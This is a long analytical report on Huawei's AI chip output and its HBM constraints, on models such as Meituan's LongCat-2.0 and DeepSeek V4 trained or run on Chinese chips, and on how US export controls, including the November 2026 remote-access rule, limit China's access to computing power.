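A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main reason Huawei cannot make more AI chips. Chinese companies had collected about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. It subtracts about 7.6 million for the chips Huawei had already made and for losses in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 350,000 910C chips, or 280,000 after further losses. Epoch AI adds 150,000 chips because smuggled memory let Huawei save part of the stockpile in 2025. It expects the stockpile to run out this year.

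Huawei responded to the shortage by designing two versions of the 950. The 950PR has slower memory, which can move 1.6 terabytes per second. This suits the part of inference in which a model reads a prompt, because the chip does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. The 950DT has HBM that can move 4 terabytes per second, and Huawei intends it for training and for writing answers. Excluding the 950PRs, Huawei's output this year is about 490,000 H100-equivalents.

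Together, these chips could still, in theory, finish the 10²⁵-FLOP run from the earlier example in less than a day. But many customers have to share them, and each also needs chips for experiments and for serving users. The shortage hurts Chinese developers mainly by limiting how much they can do at once.

### Transistor density and the projection to 2030

SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process used for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, fits 224 million. A chip with twice as many transistors in the same area can do much more arithmetic, and smaller transistors generally use less energy. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

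Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each generation, which would make the Ascend 970, due in 2028, four times as fast as the 950. SMIC's next process will probably increase transistor density by only 20%, so Huawei must get the remaining increase of about 3.3 times mostly from larger dies and more dies per package. Both changes make failures more likely and more costly. Epoch AI estimates that the 970 will be the first Ascend chip to approach the performance of Nvidia's B200, which came out in 2024.

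Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Its 2026 phone chip already does this in part, and Huawei reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre. An AI chip is much harder to stack because it is larger and hotter. If 70% of small dies work, about half of two-die stacks will have two good dies. If 12% of large dies work, fewer than 2% of stacks will. Both figures assume the factory can't test the dies and discard the bad ones before stacking.

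China has access to most of the equipment for joining dies, much of which is outside American export controls. The Dutch company Besi makes some of these machines, and the share of its sales going to China rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But Huawei does not plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, while Nvidia is expected to stack denser dies in 2028.

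Epoch AI projects Huawei's output by estimating how much HBM China can make. It assumes that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028, and that XMC will make a tenth as much. It also assumes that Huawei gets all of XMC's output and 75% of CXMT's, falling to 65% as other Chinese designers compete for it. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip. It assumes Nvidia will get 44% of the world's HBM in 2027 and 2028.

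| | Huawei (million H100e) | Nvidia (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 0.88 | 23 |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | about 0.12 | 23 |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 | nearly 100 |
| 2030, optimistic Chinese expansion | 12–18 | no estimate |

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as China can make for Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the total gap in computing power is nearly 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 times, but Nvidia gets nine times as much computing power per gigabyte, so the total gap is still about 100 times. It stays above 20 times even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. As China's memory output grows, Huawei's weaker processors become a more serious limit.

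The figure for 2030 is much rougher, because Epoch AI assumes that China will make HBM from 600,000 wafers a month, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026, and that a chip whose specifications Huawei has not published will keep up the pace of doubling. On those assumptions, Huawei would make 12–18% as much in 2030 as Nvidia makes in 2028, and Nvidia will presumably be making more by 2030.

Rated speed is also only one way to compare chips. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating answers, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Software, however, puts Huawei further behind. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, cites DeepSeek tests in which Huawei's 910C achieved only 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100.

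### How well the forecast holds up

Outsiders have underestimated Huawei before. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. In December McGuire used a deliberately high figure of 800,000, twice the highest public estimate he accepted, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made that many. If Epoch AI's figure for 2026 were too low by a factor of four, as the Commerce Department's was for 2025, Huawei's output would be 15% of Nvidia's. However, much of the unexpected output in 2025 depended on foreign parts that Huawei will struggle to obtain again on that scale. Patel and colleagues report that TSMC made more than 2.9 million dies for Huawei's Ascend chips, in violation of export controls.

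Those dies also made China's progress look faster than it was. Blablová and Rahman found that the gap in 16-bit speed between the best Chinese and Western chips had narrowed from about ten times in 2018 to three times in 2025. The Chinese chip in that comparison was the 910C. For the 950, which relies much more on SMIC, Huawei shrank the dies from about 665 mm² to 400 mm², and the rated speed fell. By the yield formula above, the smaller size would raise the share of working dies from 18% to 35%, so Huawei probably gave up speed to get more working chips from each wafer.

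Evidence about Chinese memory has been mixed since the summer. In August The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a type only one generation behind the newest. In late October Reuters' sources said that 20–30% of these chips were usable, against about 70% at SK Hynix. The sources also said that the chips performed more like the older HBM3 and that CXMT expected to start limited production within two months. A month later *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, though Huawei was shipping chips with its own brand of HBM and would not name the manufacturer.

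Chinese manufacturers would need to make about a million working HBM stacks in 2026 to supply the 240,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate. The autumn reports make that estimate look slightly optimistic, unless Huawei's unnamed supplier is Chinese and larger than outsiders think. But yields this low can improve quickly. In the example of an eight-layer stack, raising the success rate per layer from 84% to 90% would increase the yield from 25% to 43%.

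Patel and colleagues, who give the most detailed case for faster growth, argue that China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers once it has converted the production lines. CXMT has hired engineers from all three leading memory makers and stockpiled years' worth of equipment, and it could still buy key tools from Japan in 2025. But after packaging losses, even 20 million stacks would equip only about 4 million 950DTs, or 2 million H100-equivalents. That would be more than double Huawei's present output but less than a tenth of Nvidia's.

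Another assumption to test is that memory will run out before processors do. A wafer has room for about 140 dies the size of the 950's. Each chip has two dies, so if 35% of the dies work, one wafer yields about 25 chips. Making the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would then take about 3,600 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, so Huawei would need only about 6% of it.

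Industry reports suggest a tighter supply. Liang and Li write that fifteen Chinese chip designers are competing for SMIC's 7-nanometre production, which also has to serve makers of phone chips. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter. That figure also covers older kinds of chips, so it does not show how much advanced capacity is free. If processors do run short first, Epoch AI's projections are upper limits on what China can make by itself.

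Huawei's newest plans improve the outlook for its chips' performance, but not for how many it can supply. On 17 September the company brought forward the Ascend 960DT by nine months, to early 2027, according to 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, a Chinese financial news article. Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's. With the 960DT on sale, it would be about nine times as fast.

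However, the 960DT needs a lot of memory. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives its capacity as 288 gigabytes, three times that of the smaller 950DT, for twice the speed. A given amount of HBM would therefore produce a third less computing power in 960DTs than in the smaller 950DTs. The earlier launch gives Chinese developers a better chip, but it won't increase the total computing power produced while memory is the limit.

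Huawei also announced that it had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 950 "supernodes", systems that link many chips. If each had 1,024 chips, like the version Huawei displayed in July, they would contain over a million chips, nearly all the 950s that Epoch AI expects for the whole year. Most are probably smaller, since Huawei reportedly expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types in 2026. The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN reports that the next supernode will link 4,096 chips instead of the planned 15,488, and quotes experts who blame shortages of HBM and production capacity. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has admitted it cannot keep up with demand.

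Other Chinese designers add little to Huawei's output. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of China's domestic AI computing power at about 80%, so all Chinese designers together would make roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents this year. The others need the same scarce parts as Huawei. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX have all raised their prices by 20–50% as memory costs rose. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) notes that Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened. Growth in China's output of ordinary memory may help more. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that CXMT has introduced new low-power memory chips, similar to the type the 950PR probably uses.

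The newer evidence supports Epoch AI's forecast to 2028. If Huawei had twice as much usable Chinese HBM as assumed in the forecast and did not have to share any of it, it would make about 3 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 3% of Nvidia's output. The gap could also narrow if Nvidia's customers stop spending the enormous sums on which its projected output depends.

The years after 2028 are much harder to predict. Rhodium Group compared the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese companies can use, assuming Washington enforces strict controls. In 2030, the United States would have 17 times as much if Chinese chip production grows slowly and five times as much if it grows quickly. By then, China's own chip production would affect the gap more than any other factor in the scenario.

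### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that restricting chip sales to China would backfire. He reasoned that Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, which funds better Huawei chips, and that their engineers find and fix the faults in Huawei's software. Once they have switched, he argued, the United States loses the sales and can no longer threaten to cut them off. In 2025 he said "We're very, very close" about China's progress.

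Some of the evidence fits this account. According to Blablová and Rahman, Nvidia had 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls, and Huang put its share at 50% in May 2025. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* reports that Huawei's Eric Xu said the restrictions had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. James says SMIC has a captive market, and its profit nearly tripled in a year.

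Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chips anyway. A national plan from 2017, five years before the main American restrictions, named hardware as a weakness in China's bid to lead in AI. Chinese authorities also blocked imports of Nvidia's H20 after Washington had allowed its sale. McGuire suspects this was a tactic to obtain permission for better chips, so it is weaker evidence than the plan. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), also in the Global Times, quotes industry observers who call the move to domestic chips irreversible whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls. State media have reason to play down the effect of American policy, but if the observers are right, selling China more chips would not stop it from building its own industry.

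The other reply is that Chinese chipmakers lack equipment and memory more than they lack customers. Patel and colleagues report that in the 2025 trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. They estimated that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM, compared with 250,000 to 300,000 using Chinese HBM alone. The difference shows how much the memory controls limit Huawei's production. With no controls at all, however, many of Huawei's customers would have bought from Nvidia, so the estimates don't show what would have happened in that case.

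In 2026 Chinese chipmakers have more orders than they can fill, and they have raised prices. If their main problem had been a lack of customers, their output should have risen to meet the extra orders that export controls brought them. Keeping Nvidia out of China therefore adds little to Chinese production this year. Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period, because high prices and guaranteed customers pay for new factories and for research into the missing parts.

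A better test would be how Beijing and Chinese companies behave when good American chips are freely available for several years. If they cut their orders from Huawei and their investment in factories, the sales would be creating the dependence that Huang describes. If they bought the American chips and kept investing, the United States would have supplied computing power and gained little leverage. McGuire calculates that 3 million Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power in one year than it could make annually until 2028 or 2029.

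This leverage is also hard to use. A threat to stop selling chips works only if China believes it, and each time the United States carries it out, Chinese companies have another reason to avoid American suppliers.

Huang's argument applies to finished chips, which compete directly with Huawei's. A government could accept it and still restrict lithography machines and HBM, because Chinese companies need those to make competing chips. But controls on equipment also create protected markets for Chinese suppliers. SiCarrier, a toolmaker set up by Huawei, has raised $2.8 billion, and in March 2026 the Chinese company Naura introduced a machine for joining stacked dies. Chinese companies have the same incentive to replace ASML's machines, though this will take much longer than replacing a chip design.

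## What has been trained on Chinese chips

Chinese-made chips weaken outside control over frontier AI only if developers can train on them. Until 2026, Chinese companies used Huawei's Ascend chips mainly to run finished models, which is easier than pre-training new ones. The best-documented attempt to pre-train a model on Chinese chips is LongCat-2.0, which the food delivery company Meituan released on 30 June 2026.

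### How Meituan built LongCat-2.0 around weaker chips

According to the page released with its weights, Meituan's LongCat-2.0 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for each token. Meituan pre-trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens, using over 50,000 Chinese accelerators.

Each of those chips had less memory than the 80 gigabytes on Nvidia's H800, and memory became the main bottleneck. Nvidia's example of a 405-billion-parameter model uses 18 bytes per parameter. At that rate, LongCat-2.0 needs about 29 terabytes, which would fill 450 chips with 64 gigabytes each before they stored any intermediate results.

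Several features of the model save arithmetic or make better use of memory. Some of its experts return a token's data unchanged. The router can send easy tokens to these experts, so the number of active parameters varies between 33 and 56 billion. Another 135 billion parameters form a lookup table for sequences of up to five tokens. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier, smaller Meituan model with such a table beat models of the same size that had more experts instead. According to XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, adding 135 billion parameters of experts to LongCat-2.0 would hardly have improved it.

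Long texts take a lot of computation because the model normally compares each token with every earlier one. LongCat-2.0 first scores the earlier tokens roughly, then makes the full comparison with only the most relevant. It selects many of these in unbroken stretches, which a chip can read from memory faster than scattered tokens.

Meituan arranged the cluster in "superpods" of up to 48 machines, with fast links inside each superpod and slower ones between them. The company says this layout raised throughput by about 30%. Meituan used all five common forms of parallelism and added a sixth to spread the lookup table over many chips. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's own account, adds that the software discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them later. This saves memory but gives slow chips more computation to do.

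### What Meituan left out

Meituan published enough to show that the run was plausible, but not enough to show how efficient it was. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (Yang, 2026) reproduces the company's launch statement, which is the source of some of the figures.

| | Disclosed | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Over 50,000, made in China | Maker and model |
| Duration | "More than a month" | Exact length |
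| Speed | Over 1 trillion tokens a day in steady running | Utilisation |
| Improvement in utilisation | 1.5 times | Starting point |
| Failures | Daily rate down by over 70%, no rollbacks | Number of failures and time lost |

An improvement of 1.5 times could mean a rise from 12% to 18% or from 20% to 30%. Meituan had disclosed more about an earlier model. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) states that pre-training on 20 trillion tokens took less than 30 days and that the cluster was available 98.48% of the time.

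Tech Buzz China and Cunningham reconstructed the LongCat-2.0 run, and in their base case it took 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. They started from the estimate of 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and assumed that Meituan used Huawei's 64-gigabyte Ascend 910B. They took 30% utilisation from a well-tuned Huawei run on about 6,000 Ascend chips, and assumed that the cluster made progress 40% to 75% of the time.

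Meituan's throughput figure supports this estimate. Training on a trillion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, so to process that many a day, each of 50,000 chips had to complete about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP daily, close to the 5.9 × 10¹⁸ implied by the reconstruction. If each chip was rated at half the speed of Huawei's newer 910C, it averaged about 18% of its rated speed. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's assumptions give 12% to 23% after accounting for stoppages. These figures don't distinguish between slow running and frequent idle time.

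The same run would take about 390,000 chip-days on H100s, Nvidia's 2022 chip, at 30% utilisation and excluding time lost to failures. Meituan therefore needed roughly four times as many chip-days as a developer using H100s would.

Huawei almost certainly made Meituan's chips. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, reports that Meituan used Huawei's library for communication between chips. Which Huawei chip it used is less certain. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham rule out the 910C because it has 128 gigabytes of memory, but XYZ Labs points out that each of its two dies has 64. If Meituan used 910Cs and counted each die as a chip, it had about 25,000 of them.

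These "domestic" chips probably contained TSMC-made processor dies and Korean memory, like the Ascend chips that SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes. LongCat-2.0 is therefore good evidence that a Chinese company can train on chips Huawei designed, but much weaker evidence that China can make enough of those chips by itself.

### How good the models are

At its release, LongCat-2.0 was close to some leading American models on programming and further behind on web research and science. Meituan published these scores:

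| Test | LongCat-2.0 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 59.5 | 58.6 | 54.2 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 70.8 | 73.8 | 70.7 | 78.9 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 79.9 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.3 |
| GPQA-diamond (science questions) | 88.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 92.4 |

Meituan tested its own model and took most of the rival models' scores in the table from their developers' reports, so small differences mean little. In independent tests, LongCat-2.0 did less well, scoring near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. By the usual rule for estimating compute, Nemotron used about two-thirds as much in pre-training as LongCat-2.0. A lack of compute in the final run therefore does not fully explain why LongCat-2.0 trailed the frontier.

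Meituan released a successor of the same size, LongCat-2.5, on 2 November, and again trained it entirely on Chinese chips. *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破* (Qin, 2026) reports that it scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 on many benchmarks. Anthropic released those models in May and July, so by Meituan's own tests LongCat-2.5 was roughly four to six months behind Anthropic. *美团发1.6万亿参数新模型，通用Agent测试超Opus-5，国产芯特别优化* (Zhidongxi, 2026) reports a score of 38.5 on a newer version of Terminal-Bench, above GPT-5.6 Sol and below Opus 5. OpenAI had moved on to the GPT-6 series by then.

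The chips still had less than 80 gigabytes of memory each. Meituan rearranged the work so that most communication stayed inside a superpod, which raised throughput per chip by 86% over a simple form of data parallelism in a fine-tuning test on long texts. The gain therefore shows how much tuning the hardware needs, but not how it compares with Nvidia's.

### What DeepSeek has done on Ascend chips

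DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models in April 2026. The larger one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Reports that DeepSeek "trained" V4 on Huawei chips can mislead because they do not specify which stage of training.

No public evidence shows that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Ascend chips. Shen writes that V4-Pro used Chinese chips only for inference. According to AI Proem's *Part 2*, Huawei said that the smaller V4-Flash was partly trained on its chips, but did not say which stage of training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think that DeepSeek and its Chinese rival Moonshot still keep their Nvidia chips for the most important runs.

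Post-training on Ascend chips is more plausible. In a leaked talk with investors in July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that this many chips could handle DeepSeek's paid inference and much of its post-training.

Another team has shown that full post-training works on Huawei chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (July 2026) describes how engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute updated all of V4-Pro's parameters on a system of linked 910Cs. They trained the model to solve planning problems such as scheduling and raised its average score from 70.2% to 77.3%.

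With the publicly available recipe, the chips reached only 11.7% utilisation. Communication took 52% of their working time. Traffic between experts accounted for just 8%, because Huawei's system has fast links between hundreds of chips. Most of the other communication combined partial results and gradients or passed data between pipeline stages. The attention calculation was also slow, because the chips spent their time fetching scattered data, leaving their arithmetic units mostly idle. The engineers changed the parallelism and rewrote kernels, partly with an AI agent built for the job, and utilisation rose to 34.2%. A team without that skill would have needed almost three times as many chips to work at the same speed.

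DeepSeek now routinely runs inference on Ascend chips. When V4 appeared, DeepSeek expected capacity to be limited until Huawei shipped its 950PR systems in quantity later in the year, according to Chow and Chen's *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. In December, DeepSeek published the production code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports. Other developers can now adapt this code.

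Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, reports that DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the core training chip for its next model, V5. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to work mainly with Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027. A successful V5 would be clearer evidence than LongCat-2.0 that models can be pre-trained on Chinese chips, because DeepSeek is an experienced developer and the 950 depends less on foreign factories.

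### How many Ascend chips equal one Nvidia chip

Liang's ratio of four to one fits some tasks better than others. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham compared Ascend chips with Nvidia's GB300:

| Measure | Ascend chips per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 |
| Raw arithmetic and inference | 3–5 |
| Frontier training | 8–10 |

Huawei's disadvantage is smallest in memory speed, which often limits inference. By one estimate, a GB300 generates about three times as much text as an Ascend 950DT. The two chips use about the same energy per token, but Huawei's older 910C uses three times as much.

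Training depends more on arithmetic, which a GB300 does about five times as fast as an Ascend chip. Delays, failures and restarts in large Ascend clusters account for the rest of the gap.

The training ratio is the least certain of the three. It implies that Nvidia clusters turn 1.6 to 2 times as much of their rated speed into useful work. Nvidia's benchmark of GB200s reached about 42% of rated speed, but Beam's developers got only 21% from B300s in steady running, less than the Shenzhen engineers got from 910Cs. The runs trained different models, so the comparison is loose. If both kinds of cluster were equally efficient, the ratio would be about five to one.

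The quality of Huawei's chips also varies. Shan and Patel report that only some processor dies and memory stacks meet the intended standard, so Huawei makes several variants of the 950 with different speeds and memory. The slower variants would hold back the faster ones in a large training run but can still be useful for inference.

### How much domestic hardware stands in one place

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, suggests how large a cluster Chinese developers could use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site holds Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the computing power at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

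| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100e) | 81,000 | 1.1 million |
| Power for computing hardware | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Power per H100e | 2.1 kW | 0.9 kW |
| Cost per H100e | $79,000 | $32,000 |

Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power and money as Colossus 2 for the same rated speed. It also took longer to build. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the site reached its present capacity about 34 months later, in August 2026, compared with about 16 months for Colossus 2.

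Horinger is still large enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the size of the LongCat-2.0 run. At 30% utilisation, its chips could complete the run in about 48 days, not counting stoppages. To do this, Huawei would have to reserve the whole site for one job and connect its buildings, which stand in two separate zones, with a fast network.

Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, partly through a new building of Ascend 950s. Its capacity would grow about 74% in a year and a half, while that of the world's largest site has been doubling every seven months.

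### What it costs to train without the best chips

Chinese companies have completed large training runs despite American controls. But the controls have made each run take more chips, time and engineering, which limits how many runs the companies can do at once.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that a training run as large as that of Kimi K3, a more recent Chinese model, would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs. Depending on efficiency and stoppages, it could take anywhere from 33 to 146 days. The same number of GB300s could in theory finish in about five days. Because a developer also needs chips for experiments and post-training, they estimate that the whole programme would occupy 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year.

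Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of its 950DT chips in 2026. If all of them went to training, they would support three to six programmes of that size and leave none for serving users.

Developers can use chips from other Chinese companies for experiments, fine-tuning and inference, and save their Ascend chips for pre-training. Cambricon alone shipped an estimated 142,000 chips in 2025. Developers cannot simply add these other chips to an Ascend cluster, because they use different software, communication systems and number formats.

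The engineering work should shrink faster than the need for extra chips and electricity, which recurs with every run. DeepSeek, Meituan and the Shenzhen institute have all published methods for Chinese hardware, so the next developer can start from their work.

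## How US export controls work, and how much computing power gets past them

Chinese developers can train on Huawei's chips, but they still value Nvidia's more. How many Nvidia chips they can get depends on US export rules, how well officials enforce them, and whether the US government remains willing to do so.

### How an American rule covers a chip made in Taiwan

Suppose TSMC makes an Nvidia chip in Taiwan, another Taiwanese company builds it into a server, and a data centre in Malaysia buys the server. The chip may never enter the United States. The seller may still need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. It depends on five questions:

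1. Does US law cover the chip? Under the foreign direct product rule, it covers goods that companies make abroad with certain American technology, software or factory equipment. Nvidia's designs are American and TSMC's factories use American machines, so the answer is yes.
2. Is the chip fast enough to matter? BIS multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The result is called total processing performance (TPP). An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The main threshold is 4,800, just below the score of Nvidia's older A100.
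3. Where is the chip going, and who controls the buyer? Sales to China need a licence. So do sales to a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters in May. That requirement dates from November 2023.
4. Is anyone involved on the Entity List? This names foreign companies that need a licence to receive goods under US control. Huawei has been on it since 2019.
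5. What will the buyer use the chip for? Some uses need a licence whoever the buyer is.

If the first two answers are yes and there is a problem with any of the other three, the seller needs a licence. BIS then reviews the application, sometimes with a presumption of refusal. The answers often depend on what the seller knows, and in export law "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very likely, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking.

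Foreign companies have a strong reason to obey US export controls, because one that breaks them can be added to the Entity List. A chip factory cut off from American machines, parts and software would soon struggle to operate. The power of US law abroad therefore depends on the concentrated supply chain, since a factory that used no American technology could ignore the foreign direct product rule.

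BIS uses the same method for what China needs to make its own chips. In December 2024 it extended its controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with new foreign direct product rules for equipment. SK Hynix and Samsung therefore need American permission to ship most HBM to China, even though they make it in South Korea.

### From the A100 to the H200

BIS introduced the main chip controls on 7 October 2022 and has changed them many times since. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates what Chinese customers bought legally under each version.

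| Date | Change | Legal Nvidia sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on chips with both high speed and fast links | About 237,000 A800s and H800s in a year |
| October 2023 | Much stricter limits on speed alone | About 1.5 million H20s up to April 2025 |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | H20 sales stop |
| July 2025 | Washington lets H20 sales resume | Beijing restricts imports |
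| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Uncertain |

The first version of the controls exempted a chip if its links to other chips were slow enough, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links than the A100 and H100 but nearly the same arithmetic speed. BIS closed this loophole a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but a lot of memory bandwidth.

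According to Epoch AI, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with a combined arithmetic speed equal to about 220,000 H100s. That is around $80,000 per H100-equivalent for the chips alone, compared with $32,000 at Colossus 2 including the building, power and cooling. Chinese companies were evidently paying for memory speed, which they needed for inference. The controls had pushed them towards chips that are good at serving users but poor at training models.

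The January 2026 rule allows much better chips. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) lists the conditions for a licence. The seller must show that the exports won't reduce the supply to American customers, the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product. The Federal Register text also caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive. If Americans bought a million H200s, Chinese companies could buy 500,000. By ChinaTalk's count, those chips would have more computing power than all the foreign AI chips that Chinese companies had bought legally in the previous five years.

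In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader control that set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026 as part of a new rule.

### The rule of November 2026

Until then, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it was barred from buying. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to a 2009 opinion by BIS, confirmed in 2014, that its rules do not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. A data centre in Singapore or Malaysia could therefore buy restricted chips and let a Chinese developer train on them.

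BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, largely ends this. Anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, or passes it on abroad, now needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo.

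Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The 10²⁵-FLOP run from the earlier example would take about 17 months on 760 H100s at 30% utilisation. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips for experiments and small models without anyone needing a licence, but not enough to pre-train a frontier model in a reasonable time. For licensing, data centres that share work over a network count as one.

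The rule also covers chips already abroad. A data centre that bought its chips to serve other customers needs a licence before it starts providing Chinese customers with more than the threshold, even if it did not buy the chips from the original exporter. BIS's usual exemption for foreign-made products with little American content does not apply.

Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide case by case. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rental deals open to dispute. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January.

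BIS exempted commercial recommender systems because it considers them less of a security threat. Online shops and social media companies use these systems to choose which products or videos people see. But the same chips can train other kinds of models, so the exemption works only if data centre operators know what their customers are running.

Other parts of the rule deal with sales of chips:

- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with headquarters or a parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company can thus equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor cannot.
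- Chip factories and packaging companies have to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS has reduced the number of ways in which they can do this for designers from countries that need a licence. The presumption matters because a factory may not know who will finally use a chip, as when TSMC made millions of dies that went into Huawei's Ascends.

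BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or listings of the companies involved.

Companies reacted quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research company SemiAnalysis, relays reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for such projects. The rule was still in force in early December.

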